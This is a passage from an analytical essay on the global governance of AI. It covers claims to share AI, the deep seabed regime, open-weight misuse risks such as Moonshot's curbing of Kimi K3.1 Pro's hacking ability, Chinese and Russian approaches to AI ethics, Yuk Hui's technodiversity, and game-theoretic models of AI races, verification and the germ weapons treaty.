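A more general moral argument for sharing AI is that people all over the world helped create it. Companies train their models on text, images and code that these people produced, mostly without asking them. In *Political Theory of the Digital Age* (2023), the philosopher Mathias Risse argues that data are valuable chiefly for the patterns they contain, and that these patterns come from what many people do together. He therefore presumes that data should be controlled collectively unless a private owner can justify an exception. He draws on Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who argued in 1609 that no one could own the open sea, partly because a ship can cross it without making it less usable for others.

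People whose writing was used to train a model have a stronger claim to payment than the authors a novelist reads at her local library, because AI developers use nearly everything the contributors wrote and then sell a service that competes with them. This supports a share of the benefits better than joint ownership of the model, since engineers and investors contributed too. It is also unclear which group should benefit. Korean text comes mainly from Korean speakers, so the argument could support a claim by Koreans as easily as one by humanity.

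Other people have a claim because AI might affect them. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), the political theorist David Held argued that national democracy fails when governments make decisions whose effects cross borders, because the people affected abroad cannot vote those governments out. He proposed three tests for choosing the level at which an issue should be decided: how many people it affects and where they live, how severely it affects them, and whether a lower level of government could deal with it adequately. By these tests, a city can decide whether its schools use AI tutors, but the decision to release a model that could help someone design a pathogen should be made globally. Singh and Sengupta infer that Held would regard national "sovereign AI" programmes as potentially problematic, though perhaps a step toward cosmopolitan governance.

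Held's view gives a reason why a single state should not settle Sand's urgent disagreements for everyone. But the tests are hard to apply before anyone knows how dangerous a model is, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about who may decide. Like Miller, who looked for publics without a common territory, Held needs institutions that mostly do not exist. Being put at risk by a technology also does not make someone its owner. The neighbours of a chemical plant, for example, may demand a say in its safety rules without being entitled to its profits.

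The last argument is about need. If only rich countries have the best medical or scientific AI, they can use it to get further ahead. Stinckwich and colleagues found that interviewees in developing countries hoped open systems would let them skip stages of development and close digital divides. A state's need for capacity does not by itself oblige foreigners to supply it, but a duty to help people in serious need might. That duty is easier to defend for model weights than for chips, because a company that gives a hospital a copy of its model can still use the model and loses at most some sales. The duty also calls for more than weights, since the hospital needs computers and trained staff to use them. It is much weaker when the recipient wants the model to win an export market.

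These arguments support claims to a share of the gains, a say in dangerous decisions and help with basic needs, but they do not show that humanity owns AI. A state could honour all of these claims and still have authority over its own AI companies.

### Sharing the ocean floor

International law has tried common ownership on a large scale. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Mining companies had become interested in the potato-sized nodules there, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Without a new rule, the few countries able to reach the nodules could have taken the best of them.

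The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted Pardo's principle. No state may claim any part of the deep seabed, and the International Seabed Authority licenses its use on behalf of humanity. Under the original rules, a company had to propose an area large enough for two mining operations, and the Authority would choose which half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. The company also had to offer the Enterprise its mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. The rules also limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

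The United States refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and other industrial countries stayed out too. To bring them in, governments agreed in 1994 to drop the treaty's compulsory technology transfer and production limits, and to let groups of states with major interests block decisions. The United States still did not join. Falling metal prices had meanwhile made seabed mining unattractive, so there was no revenue to share. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits for American companies under US law. By the middle of that year, the International Seabed Authority had issued exploration contracts but had not agreed on rules for commercial mining.

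The deep seabed regime has had some success, since no state claims sovereignty over the area. But it is a discouraging precedent for sharing technology. States agreed to share nodules that none of them yet possessed, but the countries with mining machines would not accept a duty to share those machines. Frontier AI is more like the machines, because people made it, companies already own it, and its data centres are in the territory of particular states.

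Open weights follow an older rule of the sea, the freedom that Grotius defended. Anyone may use them, just as anyone may sail, but the freedom to sail is most useful to countries with ships. If humanity declared AI its shared property without creating a body to manage it, the companies and states with the most computing power would still control its use. A policymaker in the United Nations University study noted that a truly global public good has no sovereign nation to pay for its upkeep. The Digital Public Goods Alliance has no binding rules on the duties of the partners who build and run certified systems, according to research that Stinckwich and colleagues cite.

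A defender of sharing can answer that people can build institutions. The fishers of Alanya did so without a world government, although they lived near one another and could easily see who was cheating. States usually have to found international institutions. The governments of Norway and Sierra Leone, for example, started the Alliance with UNICEF and an Indian think tank. Cosmopolitans therefore need states to use their authority over technology to share it, which is harder if cosmopolitans deny that states have any such authority.

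### Who would pay for the next model?

If competitors can copy a model as soon as it is finished, a company may not recover the cost of training it. This objection applies most clearly to compulsory sharing. A company that chooses to share its models can still do some business with them. Moonshot publishes its weights and also sells access to the same models on its own servers, including a faster version.

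It is uncertain how much investment sharing technology can support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's closed model Fable. If he is right, the open model relied partly on investment by a company that does not share its own. But the article also reports a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Companies still invest in closed models despite this short lead, which suggests that a duty to publish after a year or two would cost them less than they might fear.

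Governments could also pay for sharing. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided manufacturers kept to a capped price. A similar fund could buy the release of a medical model and pay for its upkeep. Upkeep needs separate money because the volunteers who correct and update a model may give up, exhausted by its users. Several of the interviewed experts called this a tragedy of the commons, though the comparison with overfishing is loose because copying a model does not use it up.

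### Open weights and attackers

Public funding would not answer the objection that open weights also reach people who want to do harm. A company that runs a closed model can block abusive users and add safeguards after release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can retrain them to remove safeguards. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute warns of a lasting, irreversible danger of misuse as open models get better at hacking.

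Moonshot tried to reduce this risk with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. As Maier explains, the company had found that the model became better at attacking software as training went on, though no one had tried to teach it hacking. The ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

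It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the target run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
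| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, without obvious damage to general programming. On a standard test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the released model, just behind the closed Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Even so, an attacker who switches from Kimi K3 to the new model gets one that solves more than twice as many of the hacking tasks. Someone with enough computing power could also put security material back through further training.

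According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot does not want to publish weights that are better at hacking than every model already available. The scores fit that aim, since DeepSeek's open model did better on the test than the released Kimi model, while the uncut version of Kimi would have surpassed DeepSeek's. But this relative standard allows the general level of hacking ability to keep rising. If every developer stays just behind the most dangerous model available, each release can look harmless while attackers get a growing choice of capable models.

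The company also argued that open models help defenders, because more organisations can check their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. This is plausible for organisations with staff who can fix the flaws the model finds. A small hospital running outdated software may have no such staff, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Publishing weights can therefore spread usable knowledge but weaken protection from attack, both of which are public goods.

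Moonshot made that trade on its own. It designed the test, chose an acceptable score and put the weights on the public repository Hugging Face in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. By Held's standard, people in other countries should have had a say, but only the Chinese state had clear legal power to stop the release. In October it had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reported. Such controls might protect hospitals worldwide, but their patients would have no way to hold Beijing to account for what it chose to restrict.

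## Can political cultures govern AI differently and still cooperate?

If all countries made AI rules together, patients abroad would have some say over controls like China's. But a single global rulebook would require governments to agree on what AI is for, and they don't. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina look for a position between one standard for everyone and national systems closed to one another. They call it a multipolar architecture of responsibility, in which different political cultures govern technology by their own norms within a minimal shared framework.

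### A shared minimum

States would first agree on a few universal norms. They would also need ways to express one culture's values in another's terms, and institutions spread across several centres of power so that no country or bloc could dictate to the rest.

Suppose a Chinese company wants to sell an AI tutor in France. Chinese officials might ask whether it keeps the classroom harmonious, and French officials whether it treats all pupils equally. Someone translating between the two would look for requirements they share, for instance that the tutor must not humiliate slower pupils, and each country would decide the rest for itself. A tutor that reports pupils' political remarks to the school is a harder case. One government might see this as care for social order and the other as a violation of rights, and no translation will make them agree. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina name security,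 equity and sustainability as shared goals, but do not say what these goals prohibit or who decides when two centres of power disagree.

Their evidence against a universal standard includes two studies from 2023. As they report it, Corrêa and colleagues reviewed more than 200 AI ethics documents to see whether a global consensus existed, and found overlapping but culturally distinct sets of norms. Roche and colleagues compared more than sixty strategies and programmes from governments, international organisations and companies. Nearly 80% mentioned diversity and inclusion, but only about 20% gave concrete mechanisms for achieving them.

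Neither result is strong evidence against common rules. A shared minimum needs only some overlap, which Corrêa and colleagues apparently found. Roche and colleagues measured a gap between promises and practice, but governments of any culture can break a promise. Their more relevant complaint is that words such as "dignity" and "accountability" carry Western assumptions, while the Global South is poorly represented in the documents. That is a good reason to bring in more authors, but it does not mean that they would fail to agree. Both studies predate the EU's AI Act of 2024, so neither measures whether binding laws have since brought countries closer together.

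### Exporting responsible innovation

In *Responsible innovation for decent nonliberal peoples*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong (2016) makes a stronger argument, which does not depend on counting documents. If responsible innovation requires liberal democratic values, then nonliberal societies either cannot innovate responsibly or can do so only by adopting liberal values, willingly or under pressure. Wong finds both conclusions hard to accept.

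Wong has in mind what Rawls called "decent" nonliberal states. Such a state is not aggressive. Its law secures some basic human rights and imposes moral duties on everyone, and its officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice. It consults its people and considers different views, though it need not give each citizen an equal vote. Such a state seems able to ask whether a new technology is safe and desirable, so the first conclusion looks false. As for the second, a society's basic values change too slowly for conversion to be practical, and imposing new ones from outside would be a form of imperialism.

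Funders can exert this kind of pressure without military force. Wong gives the example of an international funder that pays only for projects with a prescribed form of public participation, so that researchers elsewhere must adopt it or go without the money. Funders routinely attach conditions to their money, but a condition like this becomes coercive when researchers have no other source of funding. Edler and his colleagues want states to avoid this one-sided dependence.

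Wong prefers to drop the assumption that responsible innovation needs liberal democracy. Drawing on the theorist Machin, he argues that a political system is legitimate if it treats individuals as equals, keeps the inequality between rulers and public within acceptable limits, makes decisions openly, and gives people a regular chance to be heard. A nonliberal state could meet these conditions, but they are demanding, and a government that met them would already be doing much of what von Schomberg asks for. Wong also concedes that if several traditions can define responsible innovation, it is unclear which value should prevail when values conflict.

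Possati's *Exploring the Geopolitical Limits of Responsible Innovation and Technology Assessment* ties the approach to a liberal world order that is now in crisis. If this is right, the weakening of the states that support the approach may help explain why it has lost influence, but does not make its principles false.

According to Bylieva and Nordmann (2025) in *Ontolytic Effects of AI*, even the seemingly neutral part of responsible innovation contains a Western value, tolerance. The EU designed the approach to carry European values, but it consists largely of procedures, which leave room for many cultures as long as everyone who takes part tolerates rival views of the good life. Someone who believes that a community needs one shared faith may find this tolerance harder to accept than any particular rule about AI.

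The multipolar architecture also requires governments to respect values they may think are wrong. Governments probably don't need to believe in tolerance to leave one another alone, since fear of conflict and the wish to trade are reason enough. But if the arrangement rests on these motives alone, it is likely to last only until one party is strong enough to do without it.

### Harmony and expert mediation in China

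In 2021 China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms for AI that list "harmony and friendliness" among the main requirements. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina connect this with the Confucian view that a good society is harmonious and that virtuous rulers keep it so. On this view, unlike Coeckelbergh's democratic one, the government already has a good to pursue, and public argument may even disturb that harmony.

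Experts therefore take over the role that the public has in responsible innovation. In imperial China, the literati were scholars who advised rulers and whose learning was supposed to make them morally fit to do so. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina describe the scientists, researchers and policymakers who write official white papers and sit on government committees as their successors, the "digital literati". These experts translate between technical knowledge, ethics and state policy, and represent the people morally without being elected.

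The same values appear in Chinese language models. Wu and colleagues (2025), whom Mikhailovsky and Seredkina cite, built a large collection of Chinese value rules, centred on harmony, for training models. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen avoid confrontation and disagree more politely than Western ones. This is good evidence that models can differ in manner, but weaker evidence of what Chinese people want, because developers choose the training rules and must satisfy the authorities.

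Mikhailovsky and Seredkina themselves write that companies gain access to national AI projects only if they follow the party line, including on censorship. They compare the Chinese system to a "technocratic Leviathan", after Hobbes's all-powerful state. This is hard to reconcile with their account of moral mediation, because experts cannot mediate if telling the government that people are unhappy with a surveillance system would end their careers.

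Culture is only one reason the Chinese public has little part in these decisions. Zhao and Liao, two researchers cited in the article, mention conflicts with traditional values, but also unclear responsibilities, weak institutions and low public awareness of existing opportunities. A government could remedy the last three without giving up Confucian values.

Wong finds more room for the public within the same tradition. The Confucian idea of *minben*, "the people as the basis", makes the government responsible for the people's welfare, so it has reason to consult them about what they need, though it would still make the final decision. Wong reports that Chinese officials have introduced several forms of public participation in science policy, mostly to collect opinions on topics they have approved. This shows that Confucian ideas can support more participation than expert mediation allows,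 though it falls well short of co-decision.

### Russia's code of ethics

Russia's approach, by contrast, responds to a shrinking population and to scarce labour in Siberia and the Arctic, where the government's strategy for 2035 foresees AI-controlled production with few workers. Decisions about AI stay at the federal level, and the president directly oversees the national strategy.

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina nevertheless think that outsiders underestimate how much cooperation there is. Their main evidence is the AI Ethics Code of 2021. The Bank of Russia, HSE University, the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Sber and Yandex contributed to it. The code holds humans responsible for what AI systems do, and calls for an interdisciplinary forecast of the consequences before any decision about AI that would significantly affect society. Each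 organisation that signs must appoint an ethics officer.

The code shows officials, companies and academics working together, and the ethics officers give it some practical effect. But the list of contributors includes no group that represents patients, workers or ordinary users. Mikhailovsky teaches at HSE University, which took part in the process he is judging.

The code is not especially Russian either. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina write that Russian AI ethics largely follows international standards and takes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation as its model. They find the code's statements of value brief and mostly declaratory, and suggest adding the ideas of the collective good, cultural identity and technological sovereignty. To support these, they draw on a Russian tradition of treating technology as part of culture, which goes back to the engineer Peter Engelmeyer in the 1890s. A distinctively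 Russian AI ethics is therefore still largely a proposal, and the existing code suggests that countries with very different governments can start from the same text.

A comparison of national models shows how hard translation between political cultures would be. In May 2025 a group led by Gu Chao of Beijing University presented a classification, prepared partly with Chinese chatbots, that rated cooperation between the state and other organisations as high in China and low in Russia. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina then consulted ChatGPT, which rated it as moderate in China and low in Russia. They accept the lower rating for China but argue that Russia deserves a higher one. Chatbot answers are poor evidence about either country. More worryingly, the scholars on each side judged their own country favourably, and the multipolar architecture would rely on such people to explain their cultures to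 others.

### Does a government speak for a culture?

A government can govern AI by national values only if it knows what those values are. In Russia, where society has almost no part in technology decisions, the government has little way of finding out. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina cite research by Repin and Ignatyev, who argue that Russian AI ethics serves to keep out foreign standards and legitimise domestic reforms. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina make a similar complaint about deliberation in responsible innovation.

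Wong's argument for tolerance does not obviously help Russia, because it applies only to decent states, and a state that has invaded its neighbour fails the first of Rawls's tests for decency. China's case is more open to dispute, but it depends on whether the state protects basic rights and genuinely consults its people, and an appeal to Confucian tradition cannot settle either question. Wong does not claim that any actual government passes Rawls's tests.

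People within one country also disagree about their traditions, so choosing a national approach means taking sides. In India, Krishna Ravi Srinivas thinks responsible innovation can be adapted to local policy and would gain from Indian ideas, but Poonam Pandey reports that others there dismiss it as a European concern with little bearing on development.

Building a model at home may not make it reflect the country. Bylieva and Nordmann describe a Russian image generator that, when given the Russian words for "our great country", produced pictures with the American flag and the Statue of Liberty. They trace results like this to the training data, and a government cannot easily replace that data with material that reflects a national culture of its own choosing.

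The best argument for letting governments speak for their political cultures is that no one else is better placed to do so. Every government, elected or not, represents a divided society, and only governments can sign a treaty on AI. Foreign critics who claim to know what Russians or Chinese people really want have no mandate to speak for them. This argument justifies dealing with existing governments, but it does not allow a government to cite "our culture" against citizens who object to facial recognition, since they belong to that culture too. A reasonable shared framework would therefore accept a government's signature but give its appeals to culture more weight where people can openly disagree with them.

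### Yuk Hui and technodiversity

The philosopher Yuk Hui also wants variety, but he does not trust the present system of states to provide it. Under his programme, which he calls technodiversity, different places would develop technologies suited to their own knowledge and ways of life. Hui invited Mitcham to give the 2022 lecture, and he presents *Machine and Sovereignty* (2024) as an initial response to Mitcham's idea of a "Tractatus Politico-Technologicus".

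In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui links this to biodiversity and to "noodiversity", his word for the variety of local knowledge, customs and beliefs. People keep such knowledge alive through tools and techniques. If the same tools spread everywhere, they make ways of thinking more alike and can harm local ecosystems. A pesticide, for example, targets the same chemical properties in insects wherever farmers spray it, but it may be beneficial in one place and disastrous in another.

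By this standard, a dozen national language models would add little diversity if they all had the same design and ran on the same chips. Bylieva and Nordmann observe that digital products from East and West are mostly near clones, and often serve to make people buy things. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina contrast "sovereign AI" with a "hegemonic AI" that imposes one set of standards on every country. But they credit the idea of sovereign AI as a complete national programme to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells much of the equipment for it.

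Hui disagrees with Mikhailovsky and Seredkina mainly about what sovereignty does. They argue that it protects diversity, because the state builds a culture's values into its technology. In *An Introduction to Machine and Sovereignty* (2025), Hui argues that a multipolar world would only continue the politics of nation-states with power divided differently. He made a similar point in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, an earlier essay in the magazine e-flux, where he called for a politics that does more than replace the United States with China or Russia.

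He also suspects that multipolarity may be merely an ideology. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who supported the Nazi regime, wanted to replace the system of nation-states with a few *Großräume*, large regions that would resist American universalism. The Russian thinker Alexander Dugin adopted this idea for his Eurasian project, which others have since used to justify the war in Ukraine. This history shows that a great power can demand respect for its difference from the West while denying a smaller neighbour the same respect, though it doesn't show that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina's more peaceful version must end in the same way.

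Hui instead wants the inhabitants of localities, such as a city, a town or a village, to help create technology rather than adapt to whatever companies give them. He thinks open-source software has not achieved this. Many programmers contributed to the Android phone system, but Google decided which applications stayed and which phones received updates.

Hui does not want to abolish sovereignty. Tan, in *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, quotes him as finding in it both a "totalizing tendency" and a "power to shield off" outside forces. Hui considers the Japanese philosopher Kojin Karatani's suggestion that a state might give its military sovereignty to the United Nations as a gift. Tan objects that this would only apply national technology internationally and leave the existing system unchanged.

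Technodiversity is easier to imagine for farming than for frontier AI. A village could adapt a small open model to its own soil and crops, but it could not train a frontier model or stop a foreign company from releasing one. Hui himself acknowledges that a place that develops technology in its own way may also have to build weapons or risk defeat by its neighbours. He answers that people can renounce technologies, and that if we assume they can't, the only future we can imagine is self-destruction. This is a reason to want restraint, but it doesn't show that an armed neighbour would exercise any.

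### When harm crosses borders

Cultural differences may justify a chatbot in Beijing that disagrees more politely than one in Berlin, but not the release from either city of a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital in Nairobi. Wong argues that outsiders should generally tolerate different views of the good life. But when research harms third parties in other countries, as cross-border pollution does, sanctions and even intervention become easier to defend because the issue is then justice for the victims. Lax rules in one country can also undermine other countries' precautions.

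Defenders of the multipolar position can answer that different rules may achieve the same level of safety. One country might license models before release, while another makes developers pay for any damage afterwards. Variety would also make it less likely that every regulator overlooks the same danger, and each could learn from the others' failures. This is a good argument for letting countries choose their methods, but some methods are unsuited to some dangers. The threat of paying damages will not deter a company much if the damages would far exceed its assets, so for the worst risks a country would need checks before release.

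Governments would also have to agree on what counts as harm. Korea could call a foreign chatbot's answer about the Dokdo islands an injury to the nation, and China could treat criticism from abroad as a threat to harmony. If each government defined harm by its own values, the exception for harm would soon cover everything they had agreed to tolerate. A workable minimum definition would cover deaths, injuries and attacks on systems such as hospitals and power grids, which governments of every culture want to prevent at home. It would leave offensive speech to national law.

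A minimum set of shared rules that covers only cross-border harm would not protect people whose own government uses AI against them. Wong argues for tolerating only states that secure some basic human rights, so anyone who relies on that argument has to include those rights in the shared framework. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina do not say whether their framework would include them. Including these rights would make agreement harder, and some governments might refuse to sign, so it may be better to negotiate technical safety separately than to delay it until everyone agrees on rights.

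Even a narrow safety agreement would require each state to show the others that its methods work. Foreign inspectors would have to test models and read accident reports, which governments that insist on their sovereignty are likely to resist. The institutions that Mikhailovsky and Seredkina want to spread over several centres of power could carry out these inspections, but only if states gave them a right of access that no government could withdraw after a bad result.

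## Can one state restrain invention when its rivals do not?

A government that admits foreign inspectors and restrains its own developers is still vulnerable to any government that does neither. Near the end of his lecture, Mitcham quotes a passage about this problem from *Thoughts on Machiavelli* (1958), in which Leo Strauss describes the ancient political philosophers' view of inventions.

Strauss writes that the classical political philosophers distrusted technological change because they saw that distrusting only political change would be inconsistent. They did not want to encourage inventions, except perhaps in tyrannies, where political change was desirable. They thought a good and wise city would decide which inventions to use and which to suppress. But it would have to encourage new weapons, because some of its neighbours cared only about acquisition and ease and did not supervise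 inventions. In this respect, Strauss concludes, "the bad impose their law on the good".

### An exception for the art of war

Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A good city supervises inventions so that they serve its citizens' way of life.
2. It can do so only while it remains independent.
3. Some neighbours will develop any weapon that might help them conquer others.
4. A city whose weapons fall behind is likely to lose its independence.
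5. The good city therefore has to develop whatever weapons its neighbours may develop, including ones it would rather suppress.

The fourth step is the weakest, since a city can also protect itself with allies, walls or a different weapon. The argument is strongest for an invention that could decide a war by itself, as some people expect of superintelligent AI. Even two well-meaning governments would reason this way if they were unsure of each other, and each would look to the other like the city that supervises nothing.

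An ancient city could presumably ban a new luxury and still build a better catapult. AI is harder to divide this way, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. If every general-purpose model counts as a possible weapon, the exception for weapons covers most of what the wise city wanted to supervise.

This is a problem for defenders of sovereignty and of cooperation alike. A state may have full legal authority over its AI companies but not dare to use it, so a foreign government in effect sets its policy. States could avoid this by agreeing to hold back together, but by Strauss's reasoning, a single state that refuses or cheats is enough to make the others start building again.

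Strauss adds that the ancients worried little about inventions becoming humanity's "masters and destroyers", because they believed that natural cataclysms kept technology from developing too far. Today inventions might cause the cataclysm, which gives even a selfish state some reason for restraint. A simple game shows when that reason is strong enough for the state to hold back.

### If building always pays

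Suppose two states each decide whether to build a powerful AI system or to restrain its development. The table gives one state's payoffs in points, and the other state's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 3 | 0 |
| State builds | 4 | 1 |

A state gets one point more by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each do better by informing on the other and so end up with longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

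Sand notes, following Parfit, that politics can redesign such situations, for example by letting the prisoners talk or by penalising fishermen who exceed a catch limit. A penalty of more than one point would make restraint the better choice here, but states have no government above them to impose it. Talking does not help by itself either, because a state that believes its rival's promise of restraint can get 4 points instead of 3 by not restraining itself. Assurance, meaning anything that convinces one side that the other will show restraint, therefore does not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

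Verification can help if the other side can act on what it learns. Let d be the chance that inspectors discover a secret project early enough for the rival to start building too. A cheating state then gets 1 point if it is caught in time and 4 if it is not, for an average of 4 − 3d. This is less than the 3 points for restraint whenever d is above one third, so inspectors can miss many violations and still deter cheating.

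States that want to restrain each other have to act quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leading and a following country, and assumes that after a late breakthrough the rival can no longer stop the project or punish it. In many disputes, states keep their word because they will have to deal with each other again next year, but that motive is weak if a government expects the balance of power to be permanent by then.

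### If an accident would hurt everyone

Now suppose that the system might cause an accident that harms both states, whoever built it. The expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability. Say it comes to 2 points for each state if one of them builds and 2.5 if both do, because a second project could also go wrong. Subtracting these losses gives:

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
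| State restrains | 3 | −2 |
| State builds | 2 | −1.5 |

A state is no longer better off building if its rival holds back. If the rival builds, the state still does slightly better by building too, because it faces the danger either way and can at least avoid falling behind. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, and the states could end up in either.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. Katzke and Futerman do not assume that governments put humanity's survival above national security. In their example, the United States considers decisive Chinese military superiority just as bad as losing control of the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, likewise argues that self-interest could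 lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

In a trust dilemma, assurance that the rival will restrain matters a great deal. If p is the chance that it will, restraint is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) on average and building is worth 2p − 1.5(1 − p). Restraint is better when p is above one third, so it can be the better choice even if the rival will probably build. A government that cared mainly about avoiding the worst outcome, −2, in which it restrains and its rival builds, would want p to be much higher before it chose restraint.

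Verification in this case mostly shows honest states that the others are honest too. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country will give up no more for cooperation than it would gain over an open race. That gain is 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma (3 − 1) and 4.5 in the trust dilemma (3 + 1.5). Any secrets inspectors might learn count toward that limit, so a government that fears accidents should tolerate much more intrusive inspection. The leading country will probably give up less, because it expects to do better in a race.

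### What leaders believe about the risk

The two games differ only in the expected loss from accidents, which nobody can measure. Suppose each state would lose 20 points in a catastrophe. A leader who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if one state builds expects to lose 2 points and is in a trust dilemma. A leader who puts the chance at 2% expects to lose 0.4 points, so building alone still brings 3.6 points, more than restraint does. Building alone is the better choice whenever the leader's estimate is below 5%. If only one leader is worried, the unworried one will build, and the worried one will foresee this and build too. Reassurance cannot change the unworried leader's choice, but better evidence of the danger or a high chance of getting caught might.

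With these numbers, restraint would be a state's best choice even against a rival that builds if the expected loss when both build exceeds 3 points. A race could add to that loss by leading developers to cut corners or by making war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would raise the chance of a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turning into war. Still, few governments are likely to hold back because of such an estimate while a rival pulls ahead.

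In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which concerns competing developers, an agreement to act safely benefits both players only if acting unsafely is risky enough. Two players who both act unsafely get 2 points each per round, while two who both act safely get 1. On these payoffs alone, the game is what game theorists call Deadlock, in which nobody wants an agreement. But unsafe players also accumulate a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, safe players can expect 59 points each and unsafe ones 68 × (1 − r), where r is the chance of that loss, so both acting unsafely becomes worse than both acting safely once r passes about 13%.

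Beliefs about the value of winning matter as much as beliefs about the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines agreements that states could verify with devices built into AI chips. It assumes that victory is worth at most 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, and concludes that breaking an agreement would be rational only if a state had odds of about three to one on winning. The figure follows if the agreement is worth 1 and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. A state that breaks the agreement and has a chance w of winning then expects 0.9 × 1.5 × w, which exceeds 1 only when w is above 0.74. If leaders thought victory was worth 3, however, a chance of about 37% would be enough. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the modest value assigned to victory.

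### The treaty against germ weapons

Governments have faced a similar choice over biological weapons. In 1969 President Nixon renounced them without waiting for other countries, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned their development, production and stockpiling but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

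The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

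The United States gave up biological weapons while its main rival was building them, and it suffered no evident harm. Strauss's good city supposedly could not show such restraint. The United States could take this risk because it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that biological weapons were of much military use. Its example is therefore good evidence that a state need not match every weapon, though it offers little guidance on a technology that generals consider decisive.

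Mistrust also helped to keep the Soviet programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in 1991 and found no weapons programme. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that inspections can correct false beliefs as well as catch violators. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to expose cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

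### How AI differs from germ weapons

A germ weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, but frontier AI is easier to detect because training it takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments can track chips far more easily than models, which anyone can copy without limit, and that only a few companies work at the frontier. But counting chips does not reveal what they are being used for. Ball also expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. If the number of chips needed fell equally fast, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years, few enough to hide. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits, which would then cover more and more ordinary computer users.

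Devices on the chips could report what the chips are doing. Ball objects that these devices would create a security weakness in every machine and, at worst, let a government spy on all AI computing. He is discussing domestic regulation, but governments would find the devices even less attractive if a rival power might exploit the weakness.

Civilians lost almost nothing when states gave up germ weapons, whereas a halt to AI progress could deprive patients of better diagnoses and companies of better tools. If those losses were large enough, both states would prefer a race to mutual restraint, as in the game Deadlock. The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with a milder version of this problem by banning hostile purposes rather than the germs themselves, so vaccine researchers may still keep anthrax. An AI agreement could similarly cover only the most dangerous work and leave most models alone.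 Checking compliance would be harder, because a state could use the same model to defend a power grid or to attack one.

Companies own most frontier models, while governments ran the germ weapons programmes. The worry about commercial secrets that helped to defeat inspections in 2001 would be much greater for AI, where a stolen file can contain a company's most valuable product. But private companies find it difficult to keep large projects secret, because their staff change jobs and talk to journalists. This helps verification mainly in countries where it is safe to talk, so an American violation would probably come to light sooner than a Chinese one. That gives Washington a reason to insist on more formal checks.

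### "Whoever wins AI wins"

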